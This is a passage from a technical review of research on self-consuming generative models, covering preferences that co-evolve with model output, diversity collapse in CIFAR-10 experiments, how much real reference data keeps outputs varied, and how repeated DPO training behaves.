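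A test with two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for summarizing and one for paraphrasing, didn't produce a reversal. Each copy trained only on the other's kind of text, and its reward on its own task hardly changed. Curation on one kind of input may therefore have little effect on another.

### When preferences follow the model

People's tastes can also change with what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions. In their model, a list of numbers $w_t$ describes what people like, and the reward of an output is how well its features match $w_t$. After each round, people's preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

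$$w_{t+1} = (1-b)\,w_t + b\,\bar\phi(p_{t+1}),$$

where $\bar\phi$ is that average and $b$ sets how fast preferences change.

If the model trains only on curated output, any possible output can be a resting point, where the model produces only that output and people like it best. An early favorite tends to win because people choose it more often, so they see more of it and come to like it more. The proof covers only cases where the favorite already dominates at the start. When different outputs have unrelated features, the favorite must initially make up more than 87.5% of the model's output.

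The experiments started from a more even mix, with each CIFAR-10 class at about 10% of the images. When simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes exceeded 95% after 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats led to cats instead. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal under either initial preference. However, $b$ was only 0.01, so preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds. The collapse would probably have looked much the same with fixed preferences.

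Wei and colleagues also prove that enough reference data leads to the same outcome from any starting point. At the sharpness of choice used in their experiments, the proof allows only about one synthetic example in ten billion, whereas the stable runs used one in ten. The theorem is therefore little help in estimating how much reference data a developer needs.

Choosing the reference data carefully can reduce the amount needed. The researchers wanted each of four expensive classes to keep at least 8% of the output. With evenly distributed real data, a 50% share left the four classes at 5.9% to 7.7%, but an 80% share met the target. A mix weighted towards the classes at risk met it with 33% real data, at about two thirds of the cost of the 80% mix.

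Shifting preferences also complicate the idea of true reward. In the airplane loop, people end up fully satisfied by their current standard, but those who started the loop might have objected to losing everything else. An approval score can rise because the model has learned what people want or because people have come to want what it produces, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

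### From kept answers to DPO

None of these experiments trained a language model with DPO. The table shows what six of the studies used.

| Study | Simulations | Images | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Control tasks | Yes | distilgpt2 |
| Ferbach and colleagues | Points on a plane | CIFAR-10 | None |
| Falahati and colleagues, *The Alignment Game* | Points on a plane | None | GPT-2, response length |
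| Falahati and colleagues, *Curated Synthetic Data* | Points on a plane | CIFAR-10 | GPT-2, response length; Qwen2.5-1.5B, helpfulness and safety |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24-dimensional model | CIFAR-10 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, summaries and paraphrases |
| Wei and colleagues | None | CIFAR-10 | GPT-2, news topics |

The mathematics for a single preference carries over fairly directly to DPO. DPO also learns from the rejected answers, so the same pairs shift the model further. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited pairs, one exact DPO update raises A's share from 0.20 to 0.47, while training on the winners alone raises it only to 0.29. Repeated DPO also converges to a single answer if the reference model is updated every round, as in on-policy training, but not if it stays fixed.

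A fixed reference model and a share of real data both protect variety, but DPO can hardly bring back an answer that the reference almost never gives. Real data can restore an answer that the model has lost because they add probability to it directly.

The protection that mixed preferences provide carries over badly to ordinary DPO, because DPO trains on pairs. If it pools the labels of a 70% majority and a 30% minority, it learns that A beats C 65% of the time and raises A's odds accordingly. When the reference model is updated each round, this repeats until C disappears, whereas C becomes rarer but survives if the reference stays fixed.

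Even if the reference model stays fixed during each training run, it can change between generations. The next model usually starts from new pre-training data, which may include the previous model's most popular answers. If so, its reference model favors those answers before anyone labels a new pair, and training with DPO on the same preferences increases the new model's preference for them.
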